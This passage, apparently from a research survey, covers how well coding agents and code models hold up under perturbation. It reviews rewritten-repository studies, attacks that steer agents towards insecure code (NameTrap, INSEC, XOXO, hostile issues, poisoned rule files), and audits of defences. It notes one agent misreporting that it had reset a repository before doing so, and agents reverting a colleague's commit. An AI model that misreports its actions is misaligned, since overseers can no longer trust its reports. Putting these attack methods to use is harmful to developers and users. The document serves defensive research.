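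The attack in *NameTrap* (2026) is even closer to a perturbation. It plants code whose variable names steer an agent towards writing a vulnerability, without needing an explicit command. In tests on command injection in Codex, bait written by Claude Haiku 4.5 worked between 5% and 55% of the time, depending on which of ten models completed the task. A filter that looks for instructions would miss these names, as it would miss XOXO's renames.

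## Coding agents on rewritten repositories: the Jagged Frontier study

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents still fix real bugs after a repository is rewritten without changing what the code does. A colleague might make the same kind of change by renaming variables or restructuring a loop. Unlike the attacks on agents described so far, these rewrites don't rely on instructions or false information. Success rates fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, far smaller than the drop dead code caused in the older models of the Montreal study.

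### Real bugs as test tasks

SWE-bench turns resolved GitHub issues into tasks for agents. Each task has the repository as it was before the repair, the text of the issue, the developers' repair (the gold patch) and two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail before the repair and should pass after it, while those in the second already pass and should keep passing. The agent gets the repository and the issue, and its patch succeeds only if both groups pass.

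These tests check what the program does, so they still work when someone rewrites the code in an equivalent form. Mahmud and colleagues left the test files unchanged and used 54 tasks: 28 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 more complex tasks. They picked only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved once, so the results provide little evidence about harder problems.

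The study tested Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode gives it separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and lets it delegate parts of the work to other agents.

### Fourteen transformations

The first nine transformations in the table rewrite existing code, and the other five insert code that has no effect.

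| Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Switch branches | Negates a condition and swaps its `if` and `else` parts |
| Split a condition | `if a and b` → one `if` inside another |
| Swap a comparison | `a < b` → `b > a` |
| Double negation | `if a` → `if not not (a)` |
| Unroll a loop | Writes out one round of a `while` loop separately |
| Rewrite a loop | Replaces a `for` loop with explicit steps through the items |
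| Reorder operands | `a + b` → `b + a`, for numbers |
| Rename a local variable | Uses a synonym, or five random letters if none fits |
| Split a string | `"error"` → `"er" + "ror"` |
| Always-true condition | Wraps a block in an `if` that always holds |
| Redundant error handler | Catches an error and raises it again |
| Dead code | Adds a block under `if False` |
| Unused string | Stores a phrase from the issue and never uses it |
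| Unused method | Adds a method with a name from the issue and a body that never runs |

The last two create decoys. Agents often look for a bug by searching the repository for words in the issue. Suppose an issue complains about the message "invalid date". The transformation could add that phrase to a function that has nothing to do with dates:

```python
def load_settings(path):
    note = "invalid date"
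    return read_file(path)
```

A search now finds both this function and the one that produces the message, so the agent has to work out which is relevant.

Preserving behaviour is harder in a repository than in a single function. Swapping the operands in `a + b` is safe for numbers but not for strings, and Python code often doesn't specify the types. Some classes inspect their own list of methods, so adding even an unused method can change what the program does. The researchers skipped every place where they couldn't establish from the code that a change was safe.

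They also tested each of the 14 transformations separately on three projects: SymPy (mathematics), sqlfluff (a checker for SQL code) and xarray (data tables with labels). They applied each transformation everywhere it would fit and ran the project's whole test suite. All 42,971 tests gave the same results as before. The researchers did not repeat this check on every rewritten repository, because a sequence of safe changes should also be safe. But many of the tasks came from other projects, where a rare unsafe change would look like a failure by the agent.

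### Building the variants

A program called a sampler produces each rewritten repository, or variant, by making random choices:

1. Draw three of the 14 transformations.
2. For each one, draw a number between 0 and 1 and include each source file with that probability. Always include the files that the gold patch changes.
3. In each included file, rewrite 70% of the places where the transformation fits.
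4. For a decoy, choose up to five words or phrases from the issue and plant each in at most ten files, plus those in the gold patch.

The transformations typically targeted about 7% of the lines of code. About 40% of variants should contain at least one of the two decoy transformations.

Like ReCode, the sampler chooses changes without using the model's responses, so Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the damage from such changes. An attacker could also deliberately combine changes, splitting the real error message to hide it from a search and adding unused strings as decoys to draw the agent elsewhere. Random sampling combined these two changes in only about 3% of variants.

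### Twenty runs against twenty variants

To separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between runs, the researchers ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, then compared the two success rates. If an agent succeeds in 18 of the 20 original runs and on 16 of the 20 variants, its success rate drops by 10 percentage points.

They used each variant only once because of how the random errors add up. Let p be the probability that the agent solves a particular variant. This probability differs between variants, with a variance of σ². Even on one variant the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which adds an average variance of ν, the mean of p(1 − p). If R runs are divided so that each variant gets K of them, the estimated success rate has a variance of

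Var = (Kσ² + ν) / R.

The ν part depends only on the total number of runs, because every run is a new draw of the agent's behaviour. The σ² part depends on the number of different variants, R/K, so it grows when the same variants are run repeatedly.

If σ² = 0.02, ν = 0.1 and R = 20, one run on each of 20 variants gives a variance of (0.02 + 0.1)/20 = 0.006. Five runs on each of four variants give (0.1 + 0.1)/20 = 0.010. The typical error rises from about 8 percentage points to 10, so with a fixed number of runs it is better to test more variants than to repeat runs on the same ones.

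This design estimates an average efficiently, but it can't show which variants are most harmful. A single failure may come from an unusually confusing rewrite or from chance, and only repeated runs on that variant would distinguish the two.

### Small drops, concentrated in a few tasks

The whole experiment took 17,280 runs. The table shows the results for each scaffold, averaged over the four models.

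| Scaffold | Benchmark | Success on the originals | Drop on the variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

In six of the 16 combinations, the 95% confidence interval for the drop lay entirely above zero. If the changes had no effect, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the overall effect is probably real. But the intervals cover only random variation on these 54 tasks and don't show how agents would do on others.

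The 6.7-point drop occurred when Opus 4.5 ran in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks, with drops of 50, 40 and 35 points, account for more than two thirds of it. The other three models lost an average of less than 0.3 points with the same scaffold and benchmark.

The task with the 50-point drop comes from Element Web, a chat program written mainly in TypeScript. The transformations apply only to Python files, so they probably didn't change the code that needed repair. A decoy in a Python script could still have turned up in a search, and chance may also explain part of the drop. Without this task, Opus's average drop would be about 5 points.

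Results for single tasks are generally too noisy to interpret. With 20 runs on each side, only a change of about 25 points or more can be distinguished from chance, and only 14 of the 432 comparisons showed one. Some of those were improvements, including a 55-point gain by MiniMax in OpenCode on a rewritten version of the plotting library seaborn, which was larger than any of the drops.

### Do some models cope better than others?

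Mahmud and colleagues call robustness a jagged frontier because no model was consistently the most stable. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of any model in mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) but the largest in OpenCode (5.5 points). MiniMax dropped more in mini-SWE-agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5 points). On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop of the four models in mini-SWE-agent but the smallest in OpenCode.

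Qwen's difference is large enough to take seriously, but many of the other gaps are only a point or two. That is within the random variation for averages over so few tasks, so part of the reshuffling is probably noise. Each model also picked the decoy words for its own tests, so the four models faced somewhat different repositories. The safer conclusion is that a model's robustness score in one scaffold is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

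Rewriting the repositories hardly changed how the models ranked by number of tasks solved. The ranking stayed the same in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark, and in the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places. An ordinary leaderboard would therefore not reveal the problem.

### Cost as a measure of robustness

An agent may still fix the bug but need more work to do it. Mahmud and colleagues measured this by comparing the cost of successful runs only, so that long failures couldn't inflate the figures. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs on the variants cost 4.0% to 22.9% more, with an increase for every model in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, the increase was 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and close to zero in mini-SWE-agent.

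The number of steps rose by at most 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which means much of the extra cost came from processing more text at each step. Some of this may be due to file length rather than confusion, since inserted code makes files longer and they take more tokens to read even if the agent understands them immediately.

Opus behaved differently in mini-SWE-agent. On every SWE-bench Verified task, it took fewer steps on the variants than on the original, about 20% fewer on average, but it wrote more than twice as many tokens per step. On SWE-bench Pro, its steps fell by only 1.3%. Random edits to different files seem unlikely to cause such a uniform change on only one benchmark, so those runs may have differed in some other way, such as a setting.

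A study of tidy and untidy code found a similar split between success and resource use. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in how well they follow coding rules. They ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 tasks. Tidier code made no difference to how many tests passed, but it reduced token use by 7% to 8%, and the agent returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Three of the pairs were private code, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The researchers removed the tenth or so of runs furthest from the median, so the figures describe typical runs better than those with the highest token use.

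### How agents reacted to the changes

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 records of agents at work, chosen mainly because something unusual had happened. The records show what can go wrong but not how often.

Decoys sometimes worked as intended. On an Open Library task, Opus searched for a word from the issue and was misled by several unused strings that contained it. Other changes caused trouble during testing. Kimi, working on the testing tool pytest, blamed a failing test on a split string near the code it was checking rather than its own work, and submitted a wrong patch.

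Some agents noticed that the code looked odd. On the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax checked the project's history, saw that the latest commit had added all the strange code, and undid that commit before making its own changes. Qwen decided to do the same on the plotting library Matplotlib, but reported several times that it had reset the repository before it did so. Opus simplified the always-true conditions as part of its patch, which took extra effort and gave it more chances to break something.

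The researchers limited the spread of decoys because agents often undid all the changes when there were too many. These runs still count as tests on rewritten code, which makes the average effect look smaller. A real project would also rarely have all its odd code in one recent commit, and an agent that undid such a commit could delete a colleague's work.

Other failures had little to do with the rewriting. One issue from the forum software NodeBB required a change that would break an existing test, but the models were not allowed to change the tests. Three models repeatedly tried to satisfy both requirements without making progress.

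### Renaming a whole repository

*A Jagged Frontier* renames only some variables inside functions. It keeps the names of files, classes and functions, which agents use to navigate the repository. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes these names too, so Django's class `QuerySet`, for example, becomes `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer shows the agent the renamed repository and converts the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. The full test also rewords the issue, reorders functions and rewrites the code around the bug.

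| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Original | New names only | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

These drops of 6.0 to 14.4 points are mostly larger than those in *A Jagged Frontier*, and much of the effect comes from the new names. Rewording the issue lowered success by at most 2 points. Gemini's drop may be unusually large because its figures come from 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of having been in its training data. More than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

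Chen and colleagues think the models had partly memorized these repositories. Given only a task's identifier and parts of the issue, the models produced correct details they had not been shown, such as the file to change, in over 65% of tasks. In over 18%, they produced parts of the actual patch or its tests. The researchers then tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.3% of them whether or not the repositories were changed, but used 22% more input tokens when they were.

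That result fits the memory explanation, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. The same relative drop as on SWE-bench Verified would be a loss of four or five tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small. Agents may also search for code that they appear to recognize. In tests on C and C++ projects for *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its attempts, but the researchers had cut off network access.

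### Hiding the code that matters

In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a more deliberate test, which shows how much a random sampler can miss. They found that GPT-5 had opened only one file in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. They therefore made the relevant code harder to find by routing each import through a chain of four files, moving constants into separate data files, and renaming the file that needed repair while placing slightly altered copies nearby.

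Rewriting the repositories reduced average success across eight models from 66.8% to 49.8% and raised the average number of files opened from under 5 to 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1 from 38.4% to 18.2%. The programs still worked the same way, but a human programmer would also need longer to find the bug. The test therefore measures both how well agents handle a more confusing repository and how much they depend on familiar clues.

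### A test that found no drop

Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, got a more reassuring result with Claude Code and Codex on 25 Java tasks. The transformations renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task, rewrote conditions and loops, and reordered methods. Over ten runs of each version, neither agent's average score fell significantly. The largest change was a gain of 2.6 points, while scores on the same version typically varied between runs by 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

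The scoring may have hidden some failures. SWE-bench gives credit only if every required test passes, but Drăgoi scored agents by the share of tests they passed. Most tasks had 100 to 400 tests. If only one of 200 tests checks the repair, an agent that leaves the bug in place but breaks nothing still scores 99.5%. The new names were also chosen to be close in meaning to the old ones, so they gave agents useful clues.

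Such studies stay small because they are expensive and slow to run. This one cost about $1,200 and took over 570 hours of computing time, mostly to build the projects and run their tests. On one rewritten task, token use ranged from 1.7 million to 19.1 million across ten runs that all got the same score. With that much variation, even a fairly large rise in average token use is hard to detect.

### Newer models and repositories that change during the work

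These experiments don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) included some of them in *SWE-Shift*, but tested whether an agent can cope when the repository or the task changes while it is working. They saved an agent's work partway through and continued it twice, once undisturbed and once after a relevant change, such as an edit by a colleague or a new requirement. Both continuations start from the same state, so earlier differences between runs can't affect the comparison.

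GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62% to 18%. These drops are not comparable with those in *A Jagged Frontier*, because an agent in that study can safely ignore every change. Here the agent has to notice the change and adapt, and it fails if it breaks any of several extra conditions. In one Django task, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a feature that a colleague had just added. All 39 original tests still passed, and only a separate check for the colleague's work caught the mistake.

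*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) varies the request instead of the repository. It rewrites formal issue reports as the kind of messages developers send to a chat assistant, arguing that the formal reports make agents look more capable than they are in everyday use.

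## Defences put under attack

Researchers have tried to protect code models by changing the model, cleaning its input or checking its output. A defence's high success rate is weak evidence that it works unless the attacker in the test knew about the defence and could adapt to it. Several prompt injection detectors seemed effective until researchers tuned attacks to them. The detector that Yefet and colleagues built against DAMP has never been tested against such an attacker.

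### Three methods for writing secure code

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited three published methods for making models write secure code:

- SVEN puts a learned prefix in front of the prompt. The prefix consists of vectors instead of words, and it steers the model towards secure code. A second prefix steers it towards insecure code.
- SafeCoder trains an existing model further on 465 security examples covering 23 CWEs, mixed with ordinary instructions.
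- PromSec works without access to the model's weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program, a scanner looks for flaws, a separate network repairs them, and PromSec derives a better prompt from the repaired program. The loop ends when the scanner finds nothing or the method reaches its limit.

For the attacks, GPT-4o rewrote the comments around the code according to fixed descriptions. The researchers used two attacks on all three methods. One turned the comment into a beginner's question, and the other reversed security advice, for instance by telling the model to disable input checks. Other attacks removed most of the comments, added comments about the code's safety or flaws, or inserted dead code.

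The inverted advice changes the meaning of the request, since a model that leaves out a check when told to is following instructions. The beginner's questions weren't neutral either, because GPT-4o had to write ones likely to lead to the flaw. On the other hand, the researchers never used a method's answers to improve an attack, so an attacker who studied one of these defences could probably do more damage.

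The table shows the share of programs that a scanner judged secure, measured as each method's developers had measured it.

| Method | No attack | Beginner's question | Inverted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, on CodeGen-2B | 93.7% | about 85% | about 81% |
| SafeCoder, on CodeLlama-7B | 89.0% | 86.3% | 80.6% |
| PromSec | 88% | 90% | 95% |

Every attack raised PromSec's score, and adding 200 lines of dead code raised it to 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair, but they also suspect that the method had learned to pass the scanner's checks.

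Inverted advice also weakened SVEN's *insecure* prefix, raising the share of secure programs from 35.2% to 46.3%. Besides containing insecure advice, the altered comments therefore seem to have disrupted the prefixes.

### Why separate scores flatter a defence

SVEN's and SafeCoder's developers measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another. A model can then score well on security by writing code that does very little:

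```python
def find_ticket(ticket_id):
    return None
```

This function can't have an SQL injection flaw because it never contacts the database. A scanner would find nothing wrong with it, but the function would fail any test that looked up a real ticket.

If 70% of a model's programs are secure and 40% work, the share that are both could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Those limits don't apply if the two figures come from different tasks. In the companion paper *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier evaluation in which 71.91% of SVEN's programs were secure but only 29.14% were both secure and correct.

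When PromSec had to write a function that reads data from a web request, its program treated the request as the wrong type of object and crashed. Two scanners (CodeQL and Bandit) and GPT-4o all judged the program secure.

### Security and function in the same test

Tessa and colleagues used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check both whether a program works and whether it is secure. They gave the methods 67 prompts and expected ten programs per prompt. They counted attempts that produced no code as failures.

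| Method and attack | Secure, CodeQL | Secure, Bandit | Secure, GPT-4o | Works and is secure, unit tests | Does not work, unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, no attack | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SVEN, beginner's question | 49.6% | 41.3% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 32.1% |
| SVEN, inverted advice | 61.0% | 49.6% | 9.3% | 1.3% | 38.4% |
| SafeCoder, no attack | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
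| SafeCoder, beginner's question | 37.3% | 36.6% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 18.7% |
| SafeCoder, inverted advice | 71.8% | 57.3% | 9.4% | 2.8% | 41.2% |
| PromSec, no attack | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| PromSec, beginner's question | 99.6% | 72.1% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 76.0% |
| PromSec, inverted advice | 99.4% | 77.8% | 26.7% | 3.1% | 70.8% |

Without an attack, the number of programs CodeQL judged secure was 7 to 22 times the number that passed the unit tests. Under attack, PromSec's CodeQL score stayed near 100%, while its unit-test score fell by about two thirds or more. SafeCoder wrote fewer broken programs when it received a beginner's question, but mainly because it produced a program in only 45.7% of attempts, compared with 73.4% without an attack.

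Much of the gap between CodeQL and the unit tests comes from broken programs, because CodeQL doesn't check whether a program works. The gap therefore doesn't measure how many flaws CodeQL missed. The companion paper, however, gives separate evidence that scanners miss flaws. In it, SVEN wrote a function that unpacks a login token in a way that lets an attacker run code. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the function, but CodeQL found nothing, apparently because it lost track of the data inside an error handler.

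The unit tests have faults too. The prompt for a similar task requires the model to load the token with `cPickle`, a Python module that is unsafe for untrusted data, but the test supplies the token as JSON, which `cPickle` can't read. A program that follows the prompt will fail, and a secure program passes only if it happens to expect JSON. These faults partly explain the very low scores in the table.

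According to the audit's abstract, only 3% to 17% of programs were both secure and functional under attack. Those figures come from a stricter rule that is meant to count only programs that pass both scanners, GPT-4o's check and the unit tests. But the figure for SVEN under inverted advice is impossible, because 9.3% of programs are reported as meeting all four conditions when only 1.3% passed the unit tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the figures match GPT-4o's verdicts to within 0.1 percentage points, so they probably leave out the unit tests. The unit-test pass rates alone are a better guide, and they fell under both attacks for all three methods, though SafeCoder's fall under inverted advice amounts to about one program.

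Tessa and colleagues also conclude that the defences damage a model's ability to write working code, but the joint test can't establish this because it didn't include the same models without a defence. The CodeGen model behind SVEN solved only 14.0% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt on its own, and 11.7% with the secure prefix, so most of its failures in the joint test probably happened because the model was weak.

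### Training on altered prompts

Adversarial training tries to make a model robust by training it on the most harmful changes. In its standard form, it looks for the weights θ that give

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here x is a prompt, y is the right output, S(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, and L is the model's error. The inner step finds the altered prompt with the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If three permitted versions of a prompt have errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, training on a random version reduces the average error, 0.7, while adversarial training reduces the largest error, 1.4. After the weights change, a different version may have the largest error, so the search has to start again.

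Repeating such a search at every step takes a lot of computation for code, because the attacker has many possible names and edits to try. The right output can also change with the prompt. If someone renames the variable `i` to `b` in the first half of a function, the second half must use `b` too.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, avoided the search by applying random changes from ReCode to the training code. They added two main refinements. The first excludes inserted typos and dead code from the training loss, so that the model learns to cope with them without learning to write them. The second penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and altered versions of a program at the unchanged tokens.

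The table shows Robust Pass for CodeGen with 6 billion parameters, averaged over HumanEval and MBPP, with ten versions of each random change.

| Part of the prompt altered | Original model | More training on ordinary code | Simple training on altered code | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 12.8% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 23.1% |
| Function name | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Code syntax | 2.2% | 2.6% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
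| Code format | 25.5% | 35.8% | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| None (ordinary pass@1) | 44.3% | 47.3% | 45.3% | 45.5% |

Including altered code in the training data produced nearly all the improvement on syntax changes. Dead code had caused most of the syntax failures in ReCode, so the model probably learned mainly to ignore it. On unaltered prompts, the model scored 1.8 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, but still higher than before any extra training. Ordinary training produced most of the improvement on changes to docstrings and function names.

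CodeFort trained and tested its models on the same ReCode families of changes, so the results don't show whether the robustness carries over to other kinds of changes. Its tests also didn't include an attacker searching for the changes that would harm the model's performance most.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested this kind of training on newer models and examined whether its benefits carry over from one type of change to another. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming instructions, altering only the task descriptions. The next table gives their average results on HumanEval and counts CodeLlama twice because they trained it at two numerical precisions.

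| Training | Solved, original prompts | Solved, altered prompts | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Unaltered instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning again produced most of the gain. The 78% drop without any training is much steeper than the same group's earlier study found for similar changes to HumanEval, so something else in the test, such as the prompt format, may have contributed to the drop.

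Altering the instructions cut the relative drop in score from 12.8% to 8.2%, but about two thirds of that reduction came from a lower score on the original prompts. On average, the models solved only half a percentage point more of the altered prompts, and the effect varied by model. CodeLlama at full precision rose from 25.4% to 29.3% on altered prompts, while DeepSeek-Coder fell from 45.2% to 42.4%.

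Judged by relative drop, training on character-level, word-level or mixed changes gave consistent gains over ordinary fine-tuning. Training on sentence-level changes did not. The number of problems solved gives a different picture. These are the results for StarCoderBase-1B, the one model for which Liu and colleagues give a full comparison:

| Changes in the training data | Original prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
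|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentence | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

After training on prompts with altered words, the model solved fewer such prompts than it did after ordinary training. Its relative drop in performance from the original prompts to the altered ones was still much smaller (3.5% compared with 13.6%) because it had also become worse at the original prompts.

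Robustness transferred poorly between levels of change. Models trained on changes at one level and tested on another beat ordinarily trained models in only two of the six cases, both tested with character-level changes. Transfer between types of character-level change was better. Training on typos or swapped letters helped the model handle random capitals about as much as training on random capitals did. Liu and colleagues recommend altering 50% to 70% of the training examples and mixing the types of change.

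Their threat model describes an attacker who tries many prompts and keeps the most harmful, but the test used changes fixed in advance.

### Cleaning the input

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and repairs suspicious input before the model reads it. Mu and colleagues built a defence of this kind, called EP-Shield, after finding that GPT-4 could spot most renaming attacks from the odd names they introduced. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on GPT-4's ratings and repairs of more than 40,000 attacked programs.

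EP-Shield rates how natural a program's names are on a scale from 1 to 5. If the score is 2 or less, it treats the program as a likely attack and replaces the strange names with ones that suit their purpose. In one example, an attack had renamed `float4` to `F256`, and the victim model described the function as calculating an "F256 value". After EP-Shield changed the name to `calculateFloat`, the model again described the function as calculating a float.

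The researchers tested the repairs on four renaming attacks, including ALERT. The table shows how often CodeBERT recovered its correct answer after a successful attack.

| Task | Fine-tuning on attack examples | GPT-4 repairs the names | EP-Shield repairs the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling whether two programs do the same thing | 89.3% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Spotting vulnerable code | 92.2% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
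| Describing code in English | 74.7% | 92.0% | 91.1% |

Fine-tuning on attack examples was much less reliable on another model, CodeGPT, where it stopped only 20.8% of attacks on the first task, compared with 98.2% for EP-Shield. EP-Shield also stopped 87% to 99.5% of attacks that used a renaming method absent from its training data, across three models used to detect vulnerable code. On an unfamiliar task, identifying a program's author, its success rate fell to between 69% and 77%.

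These figures measure how well EP-Shield repairs programs, but in use it must first detect the attack. A filter that flags programs scoring 2 or less would miss the 24% of ALERT's programs that GPT-4 scored 3 or more in the test of describing code with CodeBERT, and 43% of the programs from a second attack, Beam-Attack. Raising the threshold to 3 would catch more, but it would also flag 7% to 17% of ordinary programs, compared with 4% to 9% at a threshold of 2.

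The researchers created every attack in these tests against an unprotected model, so the attacker did not know about EP-Shield. An attacker who knew about it could reject any name with too low a naturalness score and keep searching. Mu and colleagues suggest that future attacks could use this score as a constraint. Some renames, such as the one in XOXO's Copilot demonstration, would probably pass EP-Shield even without that constraint.

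EP-Shield was also tested on models that label or describe code. For a code generator, the defence would need an extra step that records the names it replaces and restores them in the output, because the new code has to use the project's real names.

### Testing the output and trying again

The last approach is to check each answer before using it, because a model will sometimes fail. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* applies this to translating C into Rust, a language designed to prevent many of C's memory errors. A compiler and a code checker first check the translation for errors. Then a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs, runs the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Any error or difference goes back to the model with a request to fix it.

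The researchers tried this on 50 C files, 30 of them from car software that was not public. A translation counted as correct if it passed every check. With GPT-4o mini, pass@5 was 0.69 when each of the five runs allowed one attempt and 0.78 when each allowed one retry. Three more retries raised it only to 0.79. The first retry also brought the largest gain for two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini. Most files with more than 1,000 tokens still failed.

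The study then altered the C code in 51 ways, such as changing names, adding dead code and swapping loops. Most changes had little effect on GPT-4o mini. The clearest exception was moving blocks of code into separate functions, which made translation harder.

A system that can reliably check its answers can also benefit from translating several versions of the same program. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of translating each of three versions correctly, and the results are independent. It will get all three right only 34% of the time, but at least one right 97% of the time. Robust Pass counts only the cases where all three are right because a user without a check can't tell which answer is correct, whereas a system that can test the answers needs only one correct translation.

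In the C-to-Rust study, choosing the best result from a set of altered versions raised pass@5 by up to 9% compared with the original code. However, this gave the system many more attempts in total, and extra attempts on the original code would also have helped.

The researchers chose changes that might occur in ordinary work and deliberately left out attacks. An attacker who knew about the checks could aim for code that misbehaves only on an input the fuzzer is unlikely to try, just as SWExploit aims for code whose flaws a project's tests miss. The comparison also can't detect a flaw that the translation copies from the C program.

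PromSec uses a similar loop, but it checks the code with a scanner that never runs it, and most of the programs PromSec produced in the joint test did not work. Comparing outputs over many inputs would catch most of those failures, but this requires a program that already gives the right answers, which a developer asking for a new feature doesn't have.

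## The attacks compared and classified

The right defence depends on the kind of attack. For example, a filter that repairs strange variable names does nothing against a malicious bug report, and a rule against following instructions in code comments won't stop an attack that renames variables. Researchers have classified attacks in several conflicting ways.

### Nine cases side by side

For each attack, the table shows what changes, what must stay the same, how much access to the model the changes require, the goal, and how the attacker or tester chooses the changes. All nine attacks change the input to a model that has already been trained.

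| Attack or test | What changes | What stays the same | Access to the model | Goal | Choice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | A variable's name, or an added unused variable | What the program does | Weights and gradients | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Gradient steps |
| ReCode | Docstring, function name, code or layout | The meaning of the prompt | None | Any error | Random or fixed rules |
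| Montreal perturbations | The same, plus comments | The meaning of the prompt, though some changes damaged it | None for ReCode's changes, unclear for OpenAttack's | Any error | ReCode's rules, plus six searches against an unnamed model |
| CodeCrash | Names, structure, comments and printed messages | The value the program returns | None | Any error | Prepared in advance |
| INSEC | One comment added to every request | The developer's code | Outputs | Working but insecure code | Random mutation, keeping the best |
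| XOXO | Names in shared code | What that code does, and the victim's request | Outputs, sometimes token probabilities | A bug, or working but insecure code | Single renames, then combinations |
| Hostile issues (SWExploit) | Technical details in a bug report | The original bug and the project's tests | The agent's patches | Working but insecure code | A language model revises failed reports |
| Poisoned rule files (AIShellJack) | An instruction added to a rule file | The user's request | None | An unwanted command | 314 prepared instructions |
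| Rewritten repositories (Mahmud and colleagues) | Names, structure and decoys | What the repository does, the issue and the tests | None | Any error | Random sampling |

Nearly all of these changes belong to one of five types:

- Names: a variable, function or class gets a new name, as in DAMP and XOXO.
- Structure: the code takes a different form or gains parts that do nothing, such as a rewritten loop or dead code.
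- Layout: only spaces, tabs and line breaks change, as in ReCode's format family.
- Wording: the English that describes the task changes. This covers reworded docstrings, hostile issues and rule files.
- Comments: text inside the code changes, as in INSEC.

CodeCrash's print statements with false messages share features of two types of attack. Each is a working line of code, but its English text misleads the model, as a false comment does.

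The attacks aim to cause any error, a chosen error, working but insecure code, or an unwanted action. Only DAMP is judged by whether the model gives one exact wrong answer. Each false hint in CodeCrash suggests a particular wrong value, but Lam and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a failure. An attacker who wants insecure code chooses a type of flaw and leaves the exact program to the model. Unwanted actions became a serious goal once assistants could run commands, and attackers now write many hostile issues to trigger them too.

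### How published classifications divide the attacks

Several classifications sort attacks by the unit of code that changes. Mu and colleagues use three levels: token (such as a renamed variable), statement (such as inserted dead code) and structure (such as a rewritten loop). The review *Security of Language Models for Code* uses tokens, statements and blocks. *HogVul* (2026), which attacks models that detect vulnerable code, has only two levels, lexical and syntactic. Liu and colleagues in Montreal use characters, words and sentences, and separately record whether the attack changes code, a description or a comment.

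These schemes classify renaming the same way but differ on dead code. Mu and colleagues put dead code and rewritten loops at separate levels, while *HogVul* and the Montreal study group them together. This choice can affect a study's conclusions. The Montreal study's median for statement-level changes hid the harm from dead code, which would have been easier to see with Mu and colleagues' levels.

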